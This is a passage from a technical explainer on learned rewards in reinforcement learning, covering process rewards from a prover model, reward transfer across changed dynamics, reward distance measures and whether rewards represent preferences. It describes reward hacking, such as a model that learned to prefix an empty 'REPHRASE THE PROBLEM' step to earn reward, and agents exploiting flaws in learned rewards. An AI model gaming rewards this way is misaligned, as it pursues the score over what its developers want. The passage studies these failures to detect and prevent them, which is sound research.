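They measure the change using a separate model, the prover, which completes solutions from before and after each step. The difference in its success rate is the step's advantage. Using the model being trained as its own prover would add nothing, because the standard training method already calculates that model's advantages. A prover that is too strong also gives little information, because it can solve the problem from almost any point in a solution.

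Their usual prover makes K attempts and succeeds if any of them is correct. If each attempt has probability q of being correct, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. Suppose q is 0.1 after one step and 0.3 after another. With one attempt, the gap between the prover's chances of success after the two steps is 0.2. With four attempts, the chances are 0.34 and 0.76, so the gap grows to 0.42. With 32 attempts, it shrinks to 0.03 because the prover nearly always succeeds after either step. In their tests of search, four attempts generally worked best.

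When Setlur and colleagues added the prover's raw chance of success to the reward, the model learned to begin its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". A strong prover can succeed after this step, so the step earned a high score although it contributed nothing. In one case, the model then gave 104,005 as the number of ways to choose a committee of four from a club of 25 people, when the correct number is 12,650. Like the robot at the door, the model was rewarded for being in a good position. If the reward is instead the change in the chance of success, the empty step earns about 0.

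Part of the problem was that training compares only a few of the possible steps, so a high score for an ordinary step can reinforce that step before the model has found a better one. Setlur and colleagues note that in an ideal version of their training method, which compares every possible step, the raw chance and the change would have the same effect, because both rank the steps from a given point in the same order.

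Their full reward combined the change in the prover's chance with a check of the final answer. On mathematics problems, it raised accuracy by more than 7 per cent compared with rewarding the final answer alone, and reached that accuracy with about a sixth of the training data. Earlier automatic process rewards had typically gained only 1 or 2 per cent. A useful prover doesn't have to be an expert, since the best one during training was a small model that soon became weaker than the model it was helping to train.

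### When each use is safe

These rules apply when the environment is the same as the one where the program learned the score. Changed dynamics need separate tests.

- Pay a score as a reward only if waiting can't earn more than finishing. If finishing earns 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, any place where the robot can wait must pay less than 0.1 a step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is 0.01. Roughly the same limit applies to the average score around a loop.
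- Use a score as a potential when a reliable signal of success is available from another source, and set the potential to zero at the end of every episode. Compare the learning speed with training on the true reward alone, because a poor potential can slow it down.
- Use a score as an advantage only to compare actions in the same state, and don't add the results together. The score has to rank the actions correctly wherever the robot is likely to go, since later steps won't correct its mistakes. For steps of reasoning, use the change in the chance of success and keep checking the final answer.
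- Use a final score to choose among finished attempts if it agrees with people's judgements of similar attempts. This needs less accuracy than training does. But if the robot then learns from the chosen attempts and the process repeats, it is training against the score.
- If a learned score is the only evidence of success, sort the robot's attempts before training by what they actually achieved. Don't train on the score if any kind of failure scores higher than the attempts it could replace. During training, count each kind of failure separately as well as the successes.

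## Moving the reward to new conditions, and testing it first

People often learn a reward in one setting to use it in another, for example in a simulated kitchen and then a real one. Suppose a mechanic repairs the robot and crosses two wires, so that from the hall "left" now takes it to the passage and "right" takes it to the door. Nothing else changes, and the goal is still the kitchen. The robot should now go right and then forward, but whether it does depends on how value got into its reward.

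### The error that new dynamics expose

Write P for the old dynamics and P′ for the new ones. Suppose the learned reward is the true reward plus shaping with some potential Φ. If the reward takes only the state and the action as inputs, the shaping has to be an average over the places where the action used to lead:

r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE_P[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s).

Shaping is harmless under P′ only if the average is over the places where the action leads now. To see what goes wrong, add and subtract γE_P′[Φ(s′)]:

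r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + (γE_P′[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)) + γ(E_P[Φ(s′)] − E_P′[Φ(s′)]).

The middle bracket is proper shaping for the new dynamics, so it doesn't affect which behaviour is best. The last term is the transfer error, which equals γ times the difference between the expected potential under the old dynamics and under the new ones. The robot acts as if the true reward included this error.

Let Φ be the value function for the kitchen in the original building, which turns the learned reward into the table of advantages. The error is 0.9 × (1 − 0.81) = 0.171 for going left, −0.171 for going right, and zero for every other step. If no error is larger than δ in size, the errors change the total for any plan by at most δ/(1 − γ), so the robot loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ) by choosing the wrong plan. That limit is 3.42 here, which is too large to be very useful because the kitchen is worth only 0.9 from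 the hall.

The error disappears if the reward also takes the next state as an input and the potential uses the place where the robot actually arrives:

r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This contains no average over the old dynamics. The terms cancel along any path the robot takes, even if Φ uses values from a building that no longer exists. The table compares three rewards in the hall with the crossed wires.

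| Step or plan | Bare rule | Old advantages | Old values as a potential on actual transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, to the passage | 0 | 0 | −0.171 |
| Back, from the passage to the hall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, to the door | 0 | −0.171 | 0 |
| Forward, into the kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Left and back for ever | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Right, then forward | 0.9 | −0.171 | 0 |

With the bare rule or the potential on actual transitions, the robot goes to the kitchen. With the old advantages, it walks back and forth between the hall and the passage forever, because that loop scores a total of 0, which is higher than the correct route's −0.171.

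A true reward can go wrong in the same way if it leaves out the next state. If someone locks the kitchen, the robot stays in place when it goes forward at the door. A reward of 1 for the action "forward at the door" still gives it 1 for every push, or 10 in total, while a reward of 1 for arriving in the kitchen gives it nothing. Adding the next state as an input makes correct transfer possible but doesn't guarantee it. A network trained in the old hall was trained on no examples of "left" leading to the passage, so its output for that step may be wrong.

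### Why advantages copy the old behaviour

The shuttling robot is following the old policy exactly, and it would do so in any building with the same places and actions. Advantages can never add up to more than 0. The old policy always takes an action whose advantage was 0, so its total is 0 wherever those actions lead. It is therefore optimal under any dynamics, and any other optimal policy must also take only actions that were best before.

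The softmax case is similar. Let the learned reward be λ log π(a | s), where π is the behaviour in the recordings, and let the new robot earn the usual bonus for variety, −λ log π′(a | s), under its own policy π′. Its expected gain in state s is then

λ Σ π′(a | s) log [π(a | s)/π′(a | s)],

which is −λ times the KL divergence between the two policies. This is never positive, and it is zero only when π′ and π agree. The dynamics don't appear in it, so copying π is the unique best policy in every building. Without the bonus for variety, the robot may deviate from π in places, but not enough to help in the hall. With λ = 0.05, shuttling costs it 0.06 in total and going to the kitchen costs 0.17.

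A reward of this kind is a policy in another format, so moving it to a new building copies the old behaviour. That is fine if the same actions are still right, but in that case the developer could have copied the behaviour directly.

Averaging over all the rewards that fit the data might seem safer than picking one. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) derives a formula for this average, or centroid. A plan's total reward is linear in the reward function, so the plan with the highest average total across a set of rewards is also the best plan for the average reward. If the expert chooses by softmax, every reward that fits has the form λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]. The paper averages over a set in which v is bounded and symmetric around zero, so v averages to zero and only the log π term remains. For a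 different model of an erratic expert, the average is proportional to an advantage function. For an expert who never errs, it is 1 for each action the expert took and 0 for the alternatives in the same state.

Lazzati and Meletti tried this on a grid of 100 squares in which the new environment reversed the direction of each arrow action, much like the crossed wires. The resulting policies still tended to replay the expert's actions. The method is easy to compute and a reasonable compromise for someone who has no other information, but in the hall it leads to the same endless walk.

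### Two buildings and limited data

Watching people with the same wants in two buildings can determine the reward up to a constant if the dynamics satisfy the rank condition, but this result assumes unlimited data. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which two buildings satisfy it and the learned reward is still the exact opposite of the true one.

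The example has a good state that earns 1 per step and a bad state that earns 0. In the first environment, the next state is random whatever the person does. In the second, one action taken in the bad state slightly affects the next state. The rank condition holds no matter how small this effect is. But people have almost no reason to prefer one action to another in either environment, so a reward of −1 for the good state fits their behaviour almost perfectly.

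Suppose that in a third environment the bad state always leads to the good one, where the robot can choose to stay or leave. A robot that plans perfectly with the true reward stays and earns 9.5 on average from a random start, but with the learned reward it leaves every time and earns 5. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report a loss of about 4.81 under their own measure, which includes a bonus for variety.

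This happens because each environment has its own family of shaping terms, and adding a term from that family to the reward doesn't change the demonstrations there. Picture each family as a line through the true reward. Perfect data from one environment narrow the reward to that environment's line, and perfect data from two environments narrow it to the point where the lines cross. Imperfect data widen each line into a strip. If the lines are nearly parallel, the strips overlap in a long, thin diamond, and a learned reward at either end of it can be far from the true one.

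Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the angle between the families with principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines to spaces with more dimensions. The first principal angle is always zero, because adding a constant to every reward belongs to both families, so the second angle, θ₂, is the one that matters. Suppose that, under the learned reward, the experts' behaviour in each environment falls short of the best by at most ε̂. Then a robot trained on that reward under any dynamics at all loses at most

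ε = ε̂ / [ησ sin²(θ₂/2)],

where η and σ are constants that depend on the problem. The rank condition only requires θ₂ to be above zero. Reducing it from 60 degrees to 6 makes the bound about 91 times as large.

With demonstrations from a single building, the guarantee covers only similar buildings. The bound grows with the largest principal angle between the old dynamics and the new ones, and this part remains even with perfect data. The hall illustrates what "similar" means. Suppose the wires cross only some of the time, so that each move from the hall goes the wrong way with probability q. A robot using the old advantages always goes left, which is still the best policy while q is below one half. At q = 0.6 the robot loses 0.10 compared with the best policy, at q = 0.9 it loses 0.55, and at q = 1 it loses all 0.9.

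These guarantees are more useful for comparing environments than for predicting a loss. For softmax choice, the bound for two experts includes the factor exp(2R/((1 − γ)λ)), where R is the largest reward considered possible. With R = 1 and the hall's settings, this factor is e⁴⁰⁰. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and say the conditions are sufficient in the worst case but not necessary.

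The angle does predict the direction of the effect in their experiments. One simulated expert crossed a grid in a north wind and another in an east wind, each providing between a thousand and a million demonstrations. Stronger winds made the two environments more different, and the learned reward then transferred better, both to a south wind and to a grid with no wind and swapped actions.

### Choosing where to watch

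If environments are easy to reconfigure but demonstrations are hard to get, a program can choose which environment to use for the next demonstration. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) start by cycling through all the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. The program then calculates how much the best policy in each environment would change if the reward changed. It requests a demonstration in the environment where the policy is most sensitive to the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

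Villin and colleagues prove that the loss across the available environments then falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments there are. For an environment outside the set, the bound on the loss has an extra term that more demonstrations can't reduce. This term accounts for any part of the reward that matters in the new environment but doesn't affect behaviour in the available ones.

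The researchers tested the method on randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave each program 100 demonstrations from a set of ten environments, then measured its worst loss over 1,000 new ones. In one version of the test, the ten environments were about equally different from each other, and in the other, some were much more alike than others.

| Method | Equally different, loss × 100 | Unequally different, loss × 100 |
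|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active choice after cycling | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Cycling throughout | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Behaviour copied from one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

Active choice helped most when some environments were much more alike than others, because cycling through them all wastes demonstrations on near-duplicates. The last two rows matter more to anyone with demonstrations from only one environment. In that case, learning a reward and retraining on it did worse than copying the behaviour, so a learned reward doesn't necessarily transfer better than a policy.

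In a second test, with 100 random mazes, choosing mazes actively from the start took 20 demonstrations to match what cycling achieved with 100. This method often chose unsolvable mazes, where an expert who can't reach any goal wanders at random, which reveals that no ordinary square is better than another. These experiments used small environments, and the program was given the expert's level of randomness. The version that did best also skipped the initial cycling that the proofs rely on.

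In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) study the same problem from the side of a teacher who knows the reward and wants to convey it with few examples. The teacher can give demonstrations, comparisons, corrections or emergency stops. The reward is a weighted sum of known features. Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback from one environment leaves the weights ambiguous if the paths available there can't vary all the features that matter elsewhere. For example, a robot can't learn how bad lava is in an environment where it never has to pass near any.

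Their program first picks environments that complement each other, then the feedback to give within them. On ten grids not used for teaching, the learner did as well as a perfect robot with every kind of feedback. In a second set of tasks, where the robot had to avoid lava, it came close to a perfect robot's performance. When the same amount of feedback was spread evenly over the environments, the learner fell clearly short of a perfect robot in both sets. The program needed on average only 4.3 grids or 5.5 lava tasks when it taught by demonstration, but 12 lava tasks when it taught by emergency stops.

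These results are better than Villin and colleagues' partly because the problem is easier. In the lava tasks, the learner had to find only four weights, and the teacher knew the right answer. One of the four features was the distance to the goal, so the "true" reward already contained a measure of progress. That caused no trouble because each new layout had its own distances.

### A new goal in the same building

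When only the goal changes, the actions still lead to the same places, so the transfer error above is zero. In the original hall, a goal-conditioned reward that contains value can still train the right behaviour for both the kitchen and the study, because shaping is harmless there for each goal.

It is safe to compare advantages within a state when they are for one goal, but not when they are summed across different goals. Suppose a person is happy with either room, so the true reward is the sum of the two bare rules. The sum of the two advantage tables is that reward plus shaping, because adding two shaping terms gives another one. A robot that plans ahead with the summed table enters a room, because going left and then forward earns −0.9 and never entering earns −1.8. But a robot that simply takes the action with the largest entry stays at the door forever, because the entries there are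 −0.81 for going forward, −0.19 for going back and −0.181 for staying.

A goal that nobody demonstrated is harder still. The bare rule extends naturally to a new goal by giving 1 for reaching whatever place the person names, but a table of advantages can't be extended unless the program works out the route there. Good data on the kitchen and the study also don't limit how much value enters the reward for a third goal.

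If the goal and the dynamics change together, each goal has its own transfer error. With the wires crossed and the study as the goal, the signs reverse to −0.171 for going left and 0.171 for going right, so the robot shuttles between the hall and the door and never enters the study. ConTraIRL is meant for new pairings of goal and dynamics, but it needs samples of where an expert goes in each one. A developer testing a reward should vary the goal and the dynamics one at a time before varying both, because otherwise a failure could come from either.

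### Retrain a new agent from scratch

The simplest test, which needs no new environment, is to freeze the learned reward, use it to train a new agent from scratch, and measure that agent's behaviour by the true reward or by people's judgement. The test is needed because many programs learn the reward and the behaviour together. Their final agent was guided by a long series of changing rewards, so its success doesn't show that the final reward could train another agent.

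McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, made the early case for this test, which researchers had previously reported only in passing. They used simulated comparisons to teach a two-legged "cheetah" to run. With the same number of comparisons, more practice between rounds made the original agent run better, but made new agents trained on its final reward run worse. McKinney and colleagues suspect that a well-practised agent supplies mostly clips of good running, so the reward model learns little about the clumsy movements every new agent starts with.

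The cause was easier to see in a small task with two rooms, where the agent earned a reward for staying in the inner one. The original agents rarely visited the outer room, so the learned reward there was largely arbitrary and sometimes higher than anything inside. Some new agents found these false rewards and scored almost nothing. Averaging five separately trained reward models removed the failures in this task, because the models rarely made the same mistake in the same place.

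A more recent method does better on this test but doesn't fully pass it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses people's preferences to correct a hand-written reward. New agents trained on the corrected rewards behaved nearly optimally in simulations of traffic control, blood glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In the glucose task, however, behaviour got worse when training lasted much longer than it had during the corrections. The paper recommends training new agents for the same number of steps as during the corrections. That is sensible, but the need for this limit means the reward still contains errors that an agent will find if it is trained for longer.

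Retraining an agent in the same building reveals bad rewards in unfamiliar places, but it doesn't show whether the reward depends on the old dynamics. The table of advantages passes this test easily, because any new agent trained on it in the original hall goes left and then forward.

### Look for places where the robot lingers

In the hall with the crossed wires, a developer can't detect the problem from the total learned reward. The shuttling robot earns 0, the same total a robot earned before the repair for walking straight into the kitchen. The developer has to look at where the robot spends its time. Half of its steps start in the passage, where nobody looking for the kitchen would linger.

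In a small environment, the developer can find such places without training an agent, by listing the loops available under the new dynamics and comparing each loop's total reward with the total for finishing the task. The loop between the hall and the passage earns 0 and finishing earns −0.171, so the reward fails. In a large environment, the developer can instead let episodes run much longer than the task needs and record where the robot keeps returning. Lingering isn't always an error, since a person may want a robot to wait by the door for a delivery. Somebody therefore has to judge whether people would choose the place for its own sake.

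### Change one transition

Next, the developer can change one link in a simulator, retrain, and check whether the robot adapts. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) explains why good behaviour in the original environment isn't enough. Suppose a person prefers A to B and B to C, but the program has learned to rank A first, C second and B last. The robot goes to A under either ranking. If A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the person's last choice.

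The developer can use the transfer error to choose which links to alter. An action's error is large if its old and new destinations have very different values, so making "left" lead to the passage is a more demanding test than making it lead to a spot beside the door. The change must also alter which action is right, or a robot that copies the old behaviour will pass.

Opening a shortcut is a low-risk way to do this. Suppose that, with the wires in their original positions, "stay" in the passage now takes the robot through a new hatch to the door. The hatch is now the quickest way from the passage to the kitchen and is worth 0.9, while the old route through the hall is worth 0.81. The bare rule leads the robot through the hatch. The old advantages penalize the hatch by 0.081 and don't penalize the old route, so with them the robot takes the old route. It loses only 0.09 and still reaches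 the kitchen, so this test is safer to run on a physical robot than one that might leave it walking in circles.

Locking the kitchen instead tests whether the reward is for arriving or only for the attempt. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a failure of this general kind. An agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal block on a grid, and the researchers trained a reward model on an expert's behaviour. The model learned a different rule that happened to work in training. In a changed grid with an object that destroys goal blocks, an agent following the learned reward would have gone to that object and earned a true return of zero.

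### Swap the goal and hold the state fixed

This test needs no training and no simulator. The developer gives the reward model the same state and action twice, changing only the goal, and compares the two scores. In the hall, the bare rule's score changes for only two of the eight steps, the two that enter a room, while all eight scores change in the table of advantages. Going left, for instance, scores 0 for the kitchen and −0.171 for the study. Going left reaches neither goal, so the difference suggests that the score includes where the step leads.

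This is only a suggestion, because people's wants can also depend on the task. The developer can check further by testing whether the differences fit the pattern of shaping. If some function w makes them equal to γE[w(s′)] − w(s) for every step that doesn't reach either goal, value is the more likely explanation. In the hall example, the difference between the two values works as w, which is 0.19 at the door, −0.19 in the passage and 0 in the hall.

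The test misses any value the goals share. The hall is worth 0.9 for both rooms, so a bonus for being in the hall would cancel out in the comparison. Adding a goal for which the hall is useless, such as staying at the door, would reveal the bonus.

If the model also takes the next state as an input, the developer can hold the goal fixed and swap the next state in the same way. With a potential on actual transitions, going left from the hall should score 0 if the robot arrives at the door and −0.171 if it arrives in the passage. If the two scores are equal, the model's output does not depend on where the robot arrives, and any value it contains will still reflect the old floor plan.

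### Compare the reward with other rewards

When a true or trusted reward is available, a developer can measure how far the learned reward is from it. Subtracting one from the other doesn't measure this well, because shaping and rescaling can change every number without affecting the best behaviour. Researchers therefore use measures that give zero distance between rewards they regard as equivalent. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) gives this as the reason for using a "pseudometric" instead of an ordinary metric. The results depend on which rewards have zero distance under each measure.

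Gleave and colleagues' measure, EPIC, first removes potentials from each reward by computing

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the capital letters inside the brackets are randomly drawn actions and places. Whatever a potential adds to R(s, a, s′), it subtracts the same amount from the bracketed term, so the two changes cancel. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions and reports √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

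Ignoring this kind of potential is right even when the dynamics change, because a potential on actual transitions is harmless under any dynamics. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance guarantees a small loss under new dynamics, but only if the sample includes the transitions the robots make there. Suppose a learned reward follows the bare rule except that it gives 1 when "left" leads from the hall to the passage and −1 when "left" leads from the hall to the study. Neither can happen in the original hall. If the evaluator samples transitions from that hall and draws random places evenly, the two errors cancel in the averages and the distance is 0. After the mechanic crosses the wires, the robot earns 5.26 by shuttling between the hall and the passage, and it never goes to the kitchen.

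EPIC can also make a good learned reward look bad, because its averages include impossible transitions, such as a robot jumping across a room, for which the learned reward's output is unreliable. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) introduced DARD, which instead uses a model of the environment to sample next states that could roughly follow from the current one. In a task with a simulated robot arm, a policy trained on one learned reward scored 82, and a policy trained on another scored 33. EPIC placed the worse reward slightly closer to the true reward (a distance of 0.165, compared with 0.182 for the better one), while DARD ranked them correctly (0.064 for the worse and 0.050 for the better).

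A drawback of DARD is that it compares rewards only on what can happen in one environment. Wulfe and colleagues built a reward that is correct for possible transitions and random for impossible ones. Its distance from the correct reward was 0 under DARD and 0.64 under EPIC in a navigation task. The DARD result is right if the dynamics stay the same, as Wulfe and colleagues assume they roughly will, but the larger EPIC distance is a justified warning if the impossible transitions might become possible. DARD also becomes sensitive to noise when all the nearby transitions have almost the same reward, as they often do for robots that move in very small steps.

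In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) define a family of distance measures under which two rewards are equivalent exactly when they rank all policies in the same order in a given environment. One version replaces each reward with the advantages of a fixed policy, such as choosing actions at random, then puts the results on a common scale and compares them. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments, its distances correlated with the actual loss at 0.86, compared with 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD.

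Because STARC is matched more strictly to one environment, it is the easiest of the three to misuse for transfer. In the original hall, the bare rule and the table of advantages rank every policy identically, so their STARC distance is 0, although one of these two rewards fails completely once the wires cross. EPIC removes only part of the shaping in that table, because the table's entries don't depend on where the robot actually arrives. Skalse and colleagues recommend computing the distance with the dynamics of the environment where the reward will be used. For the hall with the crossed wires, that gives 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 2. This correctly indicates a problem, but it seems small for a robot that never reaches the kitchen, so the distance can't replace looking at the behaviour.

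Estimates from samples can also be far from the true distance. In a continuous task, Skalse and colleagues compared a reward with a shaped copy of itself. The true distance was 0, but the estimate was about 0.9. The estimate for the exact opposite of the reward was 1.7. The estimates still put five rewards in the expected order, so they are better for choosing between candidates than for deciding whether one is good enough.

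Outside benchmarks there is rarely a true reward to compare with. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing learned rewards with each other, because a result that several methods reach independently is more likely to be correct. But agreement is weak evidence against conflation unless the methods make different assumptions about how people look ahead. For example, two programs that return log π will agree perfectly because they have copied the same behaviour.

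## Judging whether the result still represents preferences

Suppose a developer has learned a reward from people walking to the kitchen and wants to say that it represents their preferences. This could mean that the reward predicts their choices in this building, ranks outcomes as they would, or identifies what they want for its own sake. Each claim needs different evidence, and the table of advantages from the worked example supports some of them better than others.

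| Claim | Evidence it needs | How the table of advantages does |
|---|---|---|
| The reward predicts choices here | New choices by the same people in the same building | As well as the bare rule |
| It ranks outcomes as the person would | Comparisons of whole routes with different starts and ends | Correct only for complete routes that start in the same place |
| It states what the person wants for its own sake | Choices before and after the person's information changes | Fails when the floor plan changes |

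The middle row is the least obvious. Under the advantages, going left and then forward from the hall totals 0, and going right and then forward totals −0.9, a correct gap of 0.9. But a trip from the door into the kitchen also totals 0, and so does one that starts in the passage and has to go round through the hall. People would prefer the quicker trip, which scores 1 under the bare rule, against 0.81 for the slower one.

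Researchers disagree about how many of these claims a reward must support before it counts as representing preferences.

### Wants that outlast a change of belief

Someone who wants to be in the kitchen still wants to be there after builders brick up the door. The door then loses its value, so a reward that includes that value changes even though what the person wants has not. This is the main reason to say that such a reward misrepresents preferences.

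Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) make this idea precise in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. The environment only limits which histories can happen and isn't part of the definition.

They then ask when a reward can express such preferences. Four of their conditions are the usual axioms of expected utility. The person can compare any two gambles (completeness), and the comparisons never run in a circle (transitivity). If one option ranks between two others, some gamble over those two is as good as that option (continuity). Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same flip between a banana and chocolate (independence). The fifth condition, which concerns time, is that putting the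 same step before two futures must multiply the gap in value between them by a discount factor for that step.

Bowling and colleagues prove that a reward for single steps, with a discount factor, represents the preferences if and only if all five conditions hold. That reward is then unique apart from its scale. Demonstrations left the shaping terms open, but the person's comparisons rule them out because they include histories with different starts and ends. To show that the table of advantages is wrong in the hall, it is enough to ask whether the person would rather take one step from the door into the kitchen or have nothing happen. The bare rule scores these options 1 and 0, while the advantages score both 0. The advantages therefore fit someone who doesn't care about getting into the kitchen and only dislikes waiting outside it.

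Mixing in value also hides the reasons for a preference. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine. The total value of an outcome o to her is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x),

where r(o) is what o is worth in itself, and Impact(o, x) is the difference that o makes to her expected value through its effect on another outcome x. Suppose flu is worth −100 to Miriam, and she believes that the vaccine lowers her risk from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. The vaccine is then worth −4 − (−10) = 6, even if she gets nothing from the injection itself. If she reads that this year's vaccine doesn't work, its value drops to 0 while flu stays at −100. A program that had stored a reward of 6 for vaccination would keep booking appointments. It also couldn't infer that she wants to avoid flu.

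That kind of inference matters because people never demonstrate most of what they care about. De Font-Reaulx is confident that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom because people value their health, even without having seen the stranger near a scorpion. A program can reach the same conclusion if it stores health as an end and has a model of what scorpions do. A list of total values has no entry for scorpions until somebody demonstrates a preference about them.

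### Preferences for means are real preferences

People who want to get to the kitchen do prefer being at the door to being in the passage, and would give something up to be there. Economists have a standard way to describe such preferences, the indirect utility function, which gives the highest utility a person can reach with a given budget at given prices. If someone spends everything on bread, £12 buys six loaves when a loaf costs £2 and three when it costs £4. This person would rather have £8 at the lower price than £12 at the higher one. That is a true statement about their preferences, although they want money only to buy bread.

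The value function for the kitchen is the same kind of object. It gives the highest total reward a person can get starting from each place, given a particular floor plan. Even if a developer calls it a reward, it describes something the person would choose. It is also more useful than the rule alone to anyone who has to decide quickly where to place the person.

But economists include prices as inputs. A table that gives the worth of £12 without the price of bread is right only until that price changes. The defence therefore works for a value function that takes the floor plan and the goal as inputs, but fails for a "reward" that depends on one floor plan without including it as an input. Including prices also lets an economist who knows a person's indirect utility at every set of prices work out, under standard conditions, the person's utility for the goods themselves. Observing the same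 people in several suitable buildings separates reward from value for much the same reason.

The problem is harder when people must plan before they know the situation. Suppose someone must fix the robot's whole route in advance. In arrangement A, the rooms are in their usual places. In B they are swapped, and in C they are also swapped but the kitchen is out of milk, so entering it earns 0.9 instead of 1.

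| What the person faces | Left, then forward | Right, then forward | Worth with the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| B | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| C | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Coin flip between A and B | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Coin flip between C and B | 0 | 0.855 | 0.855 |

The person prefers A to C. Yet they prefer a coin flip between C and B to one between A and B, because they must plan before seeing how the coin lands, and one plan suits both C and B. This violates the independence axiom, under which someone who prefers A to C should also prefer the flip with A in it. The choice is not irrational, and the person's underlying reward is ordinary. If they could see how the coin landed before planning, the flip between C and B would be worth 0.855 and the flip between A and B would be worth 0.9, so the reversal would disappear.

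Economists call these induced preferences because they result from a later choice of plan. In 1979 David Kreps and Evan Porteus related them to a version of expected utility in which it matters when people learn the outcome, and in 1984 Mark Machina analysed their general shape. The person picks the best plan for each gamble, so a coin flip between two situations is never worth more than the average of the two and is often worth less.

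Real preferences over means may not fit any single set of scores. A program that learned 0.9 for both A and B, and then averaged them, would value the first coin flip at twice its true worth. To represent induced preferences, a developer has to record both the layout and when people find things out.

### Desires that depend on probabilities

If we strictly separate ends from means, being in the kitchen is presumably a means to getting lunch, which the person wants because they are hungry. Under the bare rule, the kitchen counts as an end only because the example stops there. If the person learns that the fridge is empty, the reward of 1 for entering the kitchen changes in the same way as the value of the door.

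Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which he set out in *The Logic of Decision* in 1965, starts from this continuity. It has no separate category of outcomes. A person has one attitude, desirability, towards every proposition, whether it describes an action, a place or a whole life. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each one is if the proposition is true:

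des(A) = Σ P(w | A) des(w), with the sum running over those ways w.

Suppose a person wants the kitchen and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the rooms are swapped, while the robot knows the layout. "The robot is at the door" then has a desirability of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.943, and "the robot is in the passage" has 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.867. At 50 per cent the two are equal, and above that the person prefers the passage. If ordinary desire works this way, a score of 0.943 for the door records the desire correctly, but it would be a mistake to treat the score as fixed, because it changes with the person's beliefs about the layout.

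The mathematics that Ethan Bolker supplied for the theory assumes that every possible proposition can be split into more specific ones. Under this assumption, no description of an outcome is complete, so we can't remove the uncertainty from an outcome's desirability by describing it fully.

In this theory, desirability measures how welcome a piece of news is, and news can be welcome without the event causing anything good. This is awkward for learning from comparisons, because a person might prefer a clip in which the robot turns smoothly only because smooth turning suggests that the robot is well made. De Font-Reaulx avoids this problem by treating the outcome as if someone had brought it about from outside, so that only its effects count. This seems the right choice for a reward that will train behaviour, because otherwise the robot would be rewarded for looking well made.

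### Changing what the person knows

If desires depend on beliefs, a developer can change the beliefs and see which preferences remain. For example, suppose two people in the hall each choose a step left over a step right 54 per cent of the time. One wants only to be in the kitchen, and prefers left because the door is a better place to be. The other doesn't care about either room but enjoys walking left, with a reward of 0.171 for each step. In this example, both choose by bootstrapped return, the model that adds a person's forecast to the rewards in a clip. The table shows how often each person chooses left after receiving different information.

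| Person | Usual layout | Told that the rooms are swapped | Told that both rooms are locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants only the kitchen | 54% | 46% | 50% |
| Wants only to walk left | 54% | 54% | 54% |

This experiment uses the exclusion restriction from the section on inputs, since the news changes only what the person expects. Because the preferences here are weak, it would take more than 500 answers to tell 54 per cent from 50 with reasonable confidence. If both preferences were ten times as strong, the starting figure would be 85 per cent and a few dozen answers would be enough.

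As with swapping goals, the test misses any value that the change doesn't affect. Someone who prefers being in the hall may still prefer it after learning that the rooms are swapped, but not after learning that both are locked. Passing one test therefore shows only that a preference doesn't depend on the fact that was changed. The developer should try to remove each use the thing might have, but can never be certain of having found them all.

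News can also change the experience. Someone who learns that a painting is a forgery may stop enjoying it, and it would be odd to conclude that they had only wanted it as a means. People may also hear the news without taking it in, so a developer should check that their predictions have changed, for instance by asking them where the robot will end up, before drawing conclusions from their choices.

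An assistant that finds that a preference depends on a false belief must still decide how to respond. De Font-Reaulx describes a person who values smoking only because they believe it has almost no effect on their health. An assistant could help them smoke, or act on what they would want if they knew the facts. Telling them the facts is usually better, because they can then decide for themselves. That is a judgement about how to treat people, which cannot be inferred from choice data.

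### Values learned in one context

The information test assumes that people can say what they prefer once they have the facts. But experiments on learning from experience show that the context in which people learned a value can override the facts.

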